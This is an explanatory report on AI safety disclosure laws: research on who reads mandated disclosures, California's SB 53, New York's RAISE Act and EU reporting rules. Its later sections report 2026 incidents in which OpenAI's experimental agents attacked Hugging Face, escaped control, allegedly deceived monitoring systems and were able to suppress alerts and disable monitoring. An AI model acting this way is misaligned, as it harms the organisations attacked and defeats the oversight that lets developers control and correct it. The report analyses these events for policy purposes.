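# Mandatory public disclosure of AI safety tests and incidents: who reads it, who understands it and who trusts it

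## What disclosure laws are meant to achieve and how their success is measured

Mandated disclosure is information that a law requires an organisation to give to the public, its customers or an authority. Familiar examples are food labels, company accounts, mortgage terms and the hygiene grades in restaurant windows. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now adopted laws that require AI developers to report on safety tests and incidents. Some of these reports must be published, meaning that anyone can read them, such as those that California's SB 53 requires when a developer releases a powerful new model. Others go only to an authority, which is called confidential reporting here.

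The success of a disclosure law depends partly on whether people read and understand the reports that developers publish. Having to publish may also change a developer's conduct, regardless of who reads the report.

### Why legislatures require publication

A legislature concerned about a product can set a standard and punish breaches, use taxes or subsidies, or require companies to disclose certain facts and leave the response to others. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) compared these approaches by the signal that reaches the company. A standard specifies what the company must do. A pollution tax puts a clear price on an activity, and the company chooses how to respond. A disclosure law instead relies on customers, investors or voters to react to the facts, so its results are harder to predict.

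The usual reason for accepting that uncertainty is that companies know things about their products that buyers cannot find out, and often have good reasons to keep them private. Journalists and consumer groups can uncover some of this information, but they cannot force companies to release the rest. A government can require disclosure and set a common format and timetable, so that readers can compare companies.

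The information imbalance is large in AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the leading developers know the most about their own models' abilities and risks. They cited a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects in use. As a historical warning, they pointed to tobacco companies, which stressed doubt in public although their own research confirmed the harm of smoking. Publication is also especially attractive when lawmakers do not yet know what rule to write, because the reports can help them judge whether a stricter rule is necessary. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless treated transparency as a means to an end and wanted independent checks of developers' claims.

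Disclosure can support direct regulation as well as replace it. American banks must publish data on their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and district, and regulators consider those data when a bank asks to merge with another.

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argued that mandated disclosure also appeals to lawmakers because it looks cheap, easy and effective. It costs the treasury almost nothing, and the companies that bear the burden usually prefer it to harsher regulation. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which made American lenders state the cost of credit, passed the Senate by 92 votes to none. When a disclosure fails, its supporters can always conclude that it needs better wording or more content.

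### The steps between a report and its effect

Fung and colleagues described disclosure as a cycle in which a law produces new information, users notice and act on it, and the disclosing organisation notices their actions and responds. For long technical documents, the users' part needs to be divided more finely. The table lists seven steps and the usual way of measuring each.

| Step | Usual measure | Main weakness |
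|---|---|---|
| Published | Compliance counts: how many organisations have posted the document | A thin or inaccurate document counts the same as a good one |
| Found | Surveys of awareness; data on how visitors reached the page | People who have heard of a report may never have looked for it |
| Opened | Server logs; time on the page; surveys | Logs include automated visits and rarely identify the reader; survey answers overstate reading |
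| Understood | Comprehension tests | Participants read because a researcher asked them to |
| Believed | Surveys of trust | Trust can rise when the evidence does not deserve it |
| Acted on | Purchases, complaints, votes and other behaviour | Prices, news and habit also move behaviour |
| Answered by the discloser | Changes in products, practices or accident rates | The discloser often supplies the figures, and might have changed anyway |

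Readership is the share of the intended audience that opens a disclosure and spends time on it, measured by logs or surveys. Comprehension is how well readers can answer questions or make a choice using its contents. People can understand a disclosure well in a laboratory study even if almost no one reads it outside the study.

These measures can give very different results, as they do for the data sheets that American employers must post wherever workers handle hazardous chemicals. Fung and colleagues cited a review of 150 sheets in which only 11% were accurate in all four areas checked, though all 150 would have counted as compliant. In a separate test, 91 unionised workers understood about two-thirds of the information on the sheets. Yet by their own account, 80% of the workers who had received some kind of hazard information had changed their behaviour.

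A disclosure law can change behaviour without achieving its purpose. Fung and colleagues distinguished a disclosure that has effects from one that is effective, meaning that it significantly advances the purpose of the law. Congress required nutrition labels to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. If a shopper uses the label to choose biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the label has changed the shopper's behaviour but the law has not served its purpose.

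The last step is the hardest to measure. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, and reported releases fell by more than half between 1988 and 1999. Researchers found that some of the decrease came from changes in reporting, and that some factories had switched to chemicals that were not necessarily less toxic. Fung and colleagues also noted that many studies examine only one link in the chain, such as compliance or understanding.

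Having to publish can change an organisation's conduct whether or not many people read its report, and this effect on the discloser can come before publication. Some manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026), published on CLS Blue Sky Blog by law professors Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker, reports a similar effect in American mutual funds. The 20 professionals they interviewed admitted that few ordinary investors read a fund's prospectus. But they said that lawyers use it to restrain portfolio managers who stray from the stated strategy, and that updating it each year makes departments compare the text with what the fund does. The interviews are better evidence of how disclosure changes conduct than of how much it does so. Most of the interviewees produce or oversee disclosures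 for a living, and Lytton and Tucker tie the effect to credible enforcement and the threat of lawsuits.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented. Suppose 10,000 companies buy AI models and a law requires the developers to publish safety reports. Each rate below applies only to the companies that passed the previous step.

- Developers publish reports for 90% of the buyers' models, which leaves 9,000 companies with something to read.
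- 30% of those companies find the report: 2,700.
- 40% of those open it and spend time on it: 1,080.
- 50% understand it: 540.
- 60% believe it: 324.
- 20% act on it, for instance by choosing another supplier: about 65.

None of these rates is absurdly low, but multiplied together they come to about 0.65%, or 65 of the developer's 10,000 customers. Rewriting the report so that every reader understood it would only double that number, to about 130 companies. The developer might not notice losing 65 customers, and then the final step would fail too.

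An intermediary, such as a journalist, analyst, researcher, campaign group or program, can read a disclosure and pass on what matters. Suppose that one analyst reads every report and puts a short rating on a website that buyers already use. Of the 9,000 companies, 60% see the rating, 90% of those understand it, 50% of those trust the analyst and 20% of those act on it. That makes 486 companies, seven and a half times as many as without the analyst, yet the server logs for each report may show only one extra visit. Low readership is therefore weak evidence that disclosure has failed unless we know who the readers were.

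The gain carries a risk because all 486 companies now depend on one person's judgement. Journalists who covered the toxic-release data often treated pounds of chemicals as a measure of danger and wrote headlines about the "worst polluters". That encouraged factory managers to cut the total weight, which does not necessarily reduce the danger.

### Who might use an AI safety report

The public is the largest audience for disclosures but in some ways the weakest. People can switch chatbots, complain to a representative or vote, but, as Bommasani and colleagues observed, they cannot opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole by changing their own habits.

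Business customers have more leverage. A hospital or bank choosing a model can ask the developer about a test result, write a condition into the contract or add its own safeguards. Investors can sell shares or press the board if they can connect a safety problem to future losses.

Researchers can use disclosures to check methods and compare companies. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that three of them committed to continuing public disclosure of their risk assessments. Researchers need more detail than the public does, and often do not get it. System cards are the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and contain little about the evaluators'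 methods. Experts cannot judge a test from so little information, so they may understand a system card fully and still not believe it.

Journalists and campaign groups can tell people about findings in a report they will never read. Officials can use the report when they buy AI, write new rules and decide where to spend limited enforcement resources. They can also receive confidential details that would be dangerous to publish. Disclosure can also serve people inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists board members and safety staff among those whom greater transparency could reassure.

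### The dispute over whether disclosure works

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, American law professors, hold that mandated disclosure generally fails. In their 2010 article they surveyed the research on loans, medical consent, contracts and other fields, and argued that the failure is inherent in the method. For disclosure to work, lawmakers must pick a suitable problem and describe the right information, companies must interpret the rule and assemble the facts, and readers must find, understand and analyse the result. Ben-Shahar and Schneider considered it very unlikely that all of these steps would go well.

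They described two problems of quantity, overload and accumulation. Overload occurs when a single document contains more than people can process. They cited research that put this limit at probably under 75 words, while the warnings that American police give suspects about their rights average 96. Accumulation occurs across documents, because people must divide their attention among all the disclosures they receive and the rest of life. Lawmakers consider disclosures one at a time and have little reason to count the total.

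Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that information can help people, but they object to the standard package that a lawmaker prescribes for everyone. They also argue that a disclosure law can take the place of a rule that would have protected people better. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, claimed that disclosure "cannot be fixed". Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, urged policymakers to work out which problems need a meaningful regulatory response and what response would help.

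Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who directed a research project on transparency at Harvard, rated eight American disclosure systems in a 2004 paper with Elena Fagotto. They judged company financial reporting, restaurant grades and mortgage-lending data highly effective. They rated nutrition labels, toxic-release reports and workplace chemical warnings moderately effective, and disclosure of hospital errors and advance notice of factory closures ineffective.

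On this account, the effective disclosure laws were the ones whose information became part of people's ordinary routines. Users must see value in the information, receive it when and where they make their decision, and understand it. The disclosing organisation must then notice how users respond, understand that response and have a reason to care. Even then, the law fails if users or companies pursue aims that conflict with its purpose.

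Borrowers hardly used the mortgage data to choose a bank, but community groups used them to put pressure on lenders, and regulators used them to tighten enforcement. Between 1993 and 2000, the number of home-purchase loans rose by 94% for black borrowers and by 140% for Hispanic borrowers. It is uncertain how much of this increase came from disclosure, because government-backed lending expanded in the same years and researchers also credited fair-lending laws, a strong economy and low interest rates.

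The two camps are closer than their conclusions suggest. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen disclosure policies and called such policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concentrated on individuals who face an unfamiliar and complicated decision, often alone. The eight systems in the 2004 paper were mature, had strong public mandates and had been widely studied, so the sample probably favours systems that survived. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* criticises Ben-Shahar and Schneider for passing over the many situations in which disclosure seems to work. *Disclosure as Distribution* raises a different objection, that someone who thinks people have a moral right to the information would not consider a disclosure a failure because it changed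 no decisions.

A member of the public given a long AI safety report is in much the same position as Ben-Shahar and Schneider's borrower or patient, while a researcher or regulator is closer to the community groups that used the mortgage data. The general record of disclosure therefore cannot establish whether it works for AI, and the answer may differ by audience.

### Three gaps in AI data-disclosure laws

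In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this older research to laws on AI training data. Their main examples were the EU's AI Act and AB 2013, a 2024 California law that requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. They identified three gaps.

The specification gap lies between the purpose of a law and the information it requires. It can remain even when everything required is published and every reader understands it. For example, a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on her own data cannot find out from a summary stating that the data include personal information. She would need a way to search the training set for a particular item, which no current policy requires.

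The enforcement gap is the difference between what a disclosure law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues cite food labels as a warning. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the federal agencies later abandoned random sampling. AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to a particular agency, and penalties under California's unfair-competition law reach at most $2,500 per violation. Fines under the EU Act can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover. Honest disclosure may even be riskier for a developer than non-compliance, because an admission about copyrighted data can invite a far more expensive lawsuit.

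Even when a law requires the right facts and is enforced, disclosure can fail to achieve its purpose (the impact gap). Full details of how a company gathered and processed its data would overwhelm most consumers. If every capable model relies on similar data, consumers also have no alternative to choose. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the law's purpose. For example, after American law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. Shen and colleagues recommended a single clear aim for each disclosure, a common format, and rules that equip journalists, academics and non-profit groups to interpret the material for others.

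Their paper analyzes laws and earlier research, and did not measure how many people read or used an AI disclosure. It also concerns training data, which outsiders can rarely verify from the finished model. Some safety tests are easier to check, because a researcher with access to the model can repeat them. An incident inside a company can't be repeated in that way, so readers must rely on the developer, an investigator or an official who has seen the records.

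## Published safety test results under California's frontier AI law

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish their plans for managing extreme risks and to report on the tests for each release. The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 after the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The major developers already published some of this material voluntarily, but legislators wrote in the bill's findings that the reporting was not consistent or sufficient across the industry. They wanted both the government and the public to have the information, and wrote that public trust would benefit from better access to information about what frontier models can do.

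### What developers must publish

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control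 of its developer or user. The risk of a chatbot giving one patient dangerous medical advice would not qualify.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company treats a model's abilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law lets each company set its own thresholds and choose its own safeguards, but the company must follow the approach it describes and can now be fined if it does not. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

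Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They do not have to use outside evaluators. A developer that puts all this information in a system card does not need a separate report.

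Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something is missing, but not whether it would have changed the conclusion.

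The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a company manages them. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their framework. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report faces no fine under it.

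SB 53 contains very little about readability. Developers must publish their documents "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites, which should help people find them. The law sets no maximum length, standard headings or reading level, and it does not require a short version for non-specialists. The bill's findings call for standardised reporting, yet two developers can comply with documents that have completely different outlines.

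### Confidential reports and the rules elsewhere

SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. Letting outsiders use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. A company can therefore use a powerful model in its own research for months without publishing a transparency report. It must still explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, and send summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public, but the final law makes the summaries confidential and exempts them from public-records requests.

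*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes internal uses of AI that outsiders do not see as a result. Developers use their most capable models to write code, produce training data and test other models, so an undetected fault could affect the next model. The paper recommends that companies disclose how long such models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. Because details could help rivals or attackers, it proposes a general summary for the public, with the sensitive parts reserved for regulators and trusted third parties. SB 53 requires summaries for the state but does not specify which facts about internal use they should contain.

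SB 53 has since inspired laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's implementation report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law is SB 315. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. The Code relies more on confidential reporting. Signatories send their framework and a full report on each model to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission.

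| Rules | Safety framework | Confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish it | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers publish it | Periodic reports to the regulator |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories send it to the AI Office | Full model report, including how the developer has used the model and expects to use it |

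The difference affects who can check a developer. European officials may receive a fuller account than any member of the public in California, but a campaign group cannot compare a confidential report with the company's promises. The laws also differ in whom they cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found agreement on the broad outline of frontier regulation but continuing disagreement over key definitions and scope. It warned that such details have often blocked legislation.

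### Evidence about who reads them

SB 53 does not require developers to count visitors to their transparency reports, nor does it require the state to survey readers. From 2027, three state bodies must report every year on how the law is working. The Office of Emergency Services will cover incidents, the Attorney General will cover reports from employees, and the Department of Technology will review the definitions. None of them has to check whether anyone reads the frameworks or system cards, so the law will produce no official readership figure, even though informing the public is one of its stated aims.

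The identifiable readers are specialists who quote the documents in their own work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, checks twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. For each of the 780 judgements, it gives a score, the supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. It also lists earlier comparisons by the UK AI Safety Institute, the research organisation METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

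In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* assessed developers' frameworks, testing and openness. Its reviewers praised Anthropic for its relatively detailed framework and its work on testing whether models scheme or can do research on their own. They credited OpenAI with strong external testing and a comparatively broad risk assessment. The index also recommended changes for each company.

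Ziosi and colleagues analyze SB 53 for the people who must implement it. They present the law as an answer to a dilemma in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues identify choices that California still has to make, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. They also conclude that the state must strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, which is important because SB 53 does not require an independent audit.

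These specialists belong to a small community. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries, and another has joined Anthropic. A member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI. These moves do not discredit the report, since governments and developers naturally want to hire the people who understand these documents best. Close reading by a few dozen experts is little indication of how many ordinary users, business customers or investors read the documents.

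### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 shows how a specialist can use the published documents. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, compared OpenAI's framework with its disclosures about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released the previous week (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune).

OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. Under its framework, a high rating calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. If so, the company had failed to follow its own framework, and SB 53 now prohibits such failures.

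OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It had written in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

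Part of this argument is about what a published text means, so any careful reader can take part. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that they did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before it released the model. A lawyer who works on AI policy and the company that wrote the framework disagreed about what it required, which is limited evidence that the framework is hard to understand, and ordinary readers are unlikely to do better.

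The rest of the argument concerns the model. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It used other tests as proxies and said that its experts, including an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. An outsider cannot settle the question without knowing how well the proxies track real autonomy and what the internal experts considered. How much weight readers give the experts' judgement may also depend on how independent they think the group is. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the group.

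SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith, but has no equivalent exemption for a company that fails to comply with its framework. An honest misreading might therefore protect OpenAI from a charge over its statements but not from one over its compliance. A court would have to decide, and only after the Attorney General sued. His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome appears to have become public.

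In this episode, the published documents worked partly as the Legislature intended. A small group found an apparent contradiction within days, a journalist reported it and the company had to explain itself. OpenAI had a framework before SB 53 existed, so the same comparison would have been possible without the law. The law added the possibility of a penalty, which remains untested in this case.

### How much the frameworks promise

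The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had linked a specific rating to specific safeguards. Many framework commitments are much looser. In December 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and the AI company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

Those scores are low partly because *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* drew its criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. To test what was feasible for AI companies, the researchers also calculated the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

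The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. The imaginary company scored 75% on governance, while the median real company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and all twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and many kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development.

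That vagueness matters more under SB 53, because the law enforces whatever a company has written. A developer that says it "may consider" a safeguard is much harder to accuse of breaking a promise than one that commits to a specific safeguard at a specific threshold. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low minimum standard, since a company basically adopts a plan of its choice and has to be honest about it. The possibility of a fine could even encourage lawyers to remove precise commitments from the next version of a plan, though nobody has shown that this has happened because of SB 53.

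The researchers found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to justify any material change in public, but it does not prevent such changes. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company had retreated from earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic had received the highest score in December, but the outside reviewers still considered its qualitative thresholds too imprecise and asked it to replace them with quantitative ones tied to risk.

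The SaferAI scores measure what companies have committed to on paper, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The researchers also recorded whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and they acknowledged that scoring involves subjective judgement. They concluded that the frameworks currently do more to help companies develop their own risk management than to help outsiders hold them to account. That would be disappointing for California's law, which relies on outsiders to notice when a company breaks its commitments.

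### Whether a reader could check the results

Unlike a framework, a system card contains measurements as well as promises. Many of these measurements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To repeat a benchmark test, another researcher has to know the settings, because changing them can change the score. The settings include the exact wording of the prompt, the maximum length of an answer, whether the model could reason before answering, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

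Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined how often this information is available. They built a system that collects published results and shows what each one lacks. It covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Of the individual measurements, 96.5% lacked at least one field that the researchers considered necessary to reproduce a result.

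Developers' own results were the least complete. Where a developer and an outside party both reported a result, outside parties filled in 16.6% of the necessary fields and developers filled in 0.0%. Across all benchmarks, the typical one had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for.

Even a simple score can be hard to interpret. Reuel and colleagues cite a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. MATH is a family of tests, and the score is the model's accuracy on one advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by one organisation. Someone who compared it with another model's score on a different part would draw a false conclusion, even if both companies had reported their numbers honestly.

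Independent second measurements would reduce the need to trust the original ones, but they are rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of a model and a benchmark. When several organisations had measured the same combination, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences may simply reflect different settings, but they still make a single published score a weak basis for a decision, particularly if its settings are missing.

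These figures cover public reporting on AI models in general and do not measure compliance with SB 53. The system that produced them takes its data from shared repositories, so it may count a setting as missing when the developer disclosed it in a document that nobody had added to the database. The real gaps in system cards could therefore be smaller. SB 53 requires only summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, so a developer could satisfy that requirement without disclosing the prompts or settings of any test.

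Publishing everything would sometimes be unwise. For example, the questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge could help people who want to build such weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that many important details should remain confidential and need expert judgement to interpret, so it recommends auditors who can see them and publish their conclusions. With only the public evidence, a careful reader can check whether the required documents exist, whether they agree with each other and whether the developer involved outsiders, but usually cannot tell whether the tests were good enough.

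### What officials and developers have done

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the July attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53, its frontier AI law.

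Bonta's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own publications. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experimental tests, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

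OpenAI's spokesperson cited the same kind of material in its defence, saying the company had been open about the problem and had published detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta maintains that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent enough. His office told the Los Angeles Times that the company had not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The allegations have not been tested in court, but they show that officials read what developers publish and that openness about safety, like openness about training data, can have legal consequences.

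The models involved in the July attack were experimental versions under test, and SB 53 does not require a transparency report at that stage. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to cover it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development. Because the company made this request after a serious public incident, it is poor evidence that publishing system cards had changed the company's position.

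State officials are also considering measures beyond disclosure. On 18 November California released recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, in the legal news service Law360).

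## Reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems in 2026

SB 53's rules on incidents, unlike its transparency reports, also cover models that a developer has not released, such as those whose agents attacked Hugging Face. However, the rules apply only to a "critical safety incident", and most of the break-ins that became known in 2026 probably do not meet that definition.

When an incident does qualify, the developer reports it to officials in confidence, and the public has had to rely on other accounts. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed such break-ins weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

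### Who receives an incident report

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

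Members of the public can file reports through the same portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes as confidential. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. A company attacked by someone else's AI agents would presumably report as a member of the public, so the office would have no duty to review the company's report.

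Developers' reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The office may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to security and trade secrets.

New York adopted the same definition with a shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will give developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. This wording makes it harder for a developer to argue, as one could in California, that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended. New York's confidentiality clause exempts the reports from the state's freedom-of-information law, even if the office sends them to another government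 body.

The European rules require much more detail. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the reporting period. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause and describe any related pattern, including near misses. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

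| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Who sees it | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual summary, from 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual summary, from January 2028 |
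| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No general duty to publish incident reports |

The European Code also directs companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but lets them choose the method. A company with poor monitoring could miss an incident, in which case the 15-day reporting period would never begin.

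Neither American law requires a developer to tell the organisation that its agents attacked. Their only deadlines are for telling officials.

Both states could eventually accept reports made under federal rules instead. California could do so even if those rules don't require a report to the state, so its Office of Emergency Services might never hear about an incident. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send its own office a copy at the same time.

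### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition has four parts, and an event needs to satisfy only one of them. In the copy of the law held by an online archive, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they are:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the alteration or theft of those weights, "that results in death or bodily injury" (weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds);
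- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It does not count if this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

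The first part of the definition covers people or programs that break in to reach the model. In the 2026 cases, the model's agents broke out and reached someone else's systems. No part of the definition covers that kind of incident by itself.

The attack on Hugging Face involved two of the dangers that the law lists under catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But a catastrophic risk must also reach the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and no public account of the attack describes harm on that scale.

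The third part fails for a similar reason. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody has reported any resulting deaths or physical injuries.

The remaining route, deception, is the most plausible because it requires no actual harm. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models hid their misbehaviour and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception. OpenAI could try to invoke it because the July attack happened during an evaluation, but that evaluation tested the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A lawyer would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, and that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

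OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring fits this part of the definition better, because it concerned agents working inside the company. Meeting the definition would still depend on whether the agents used deception and how much the risk had increased, and the developer is the first to judge both.

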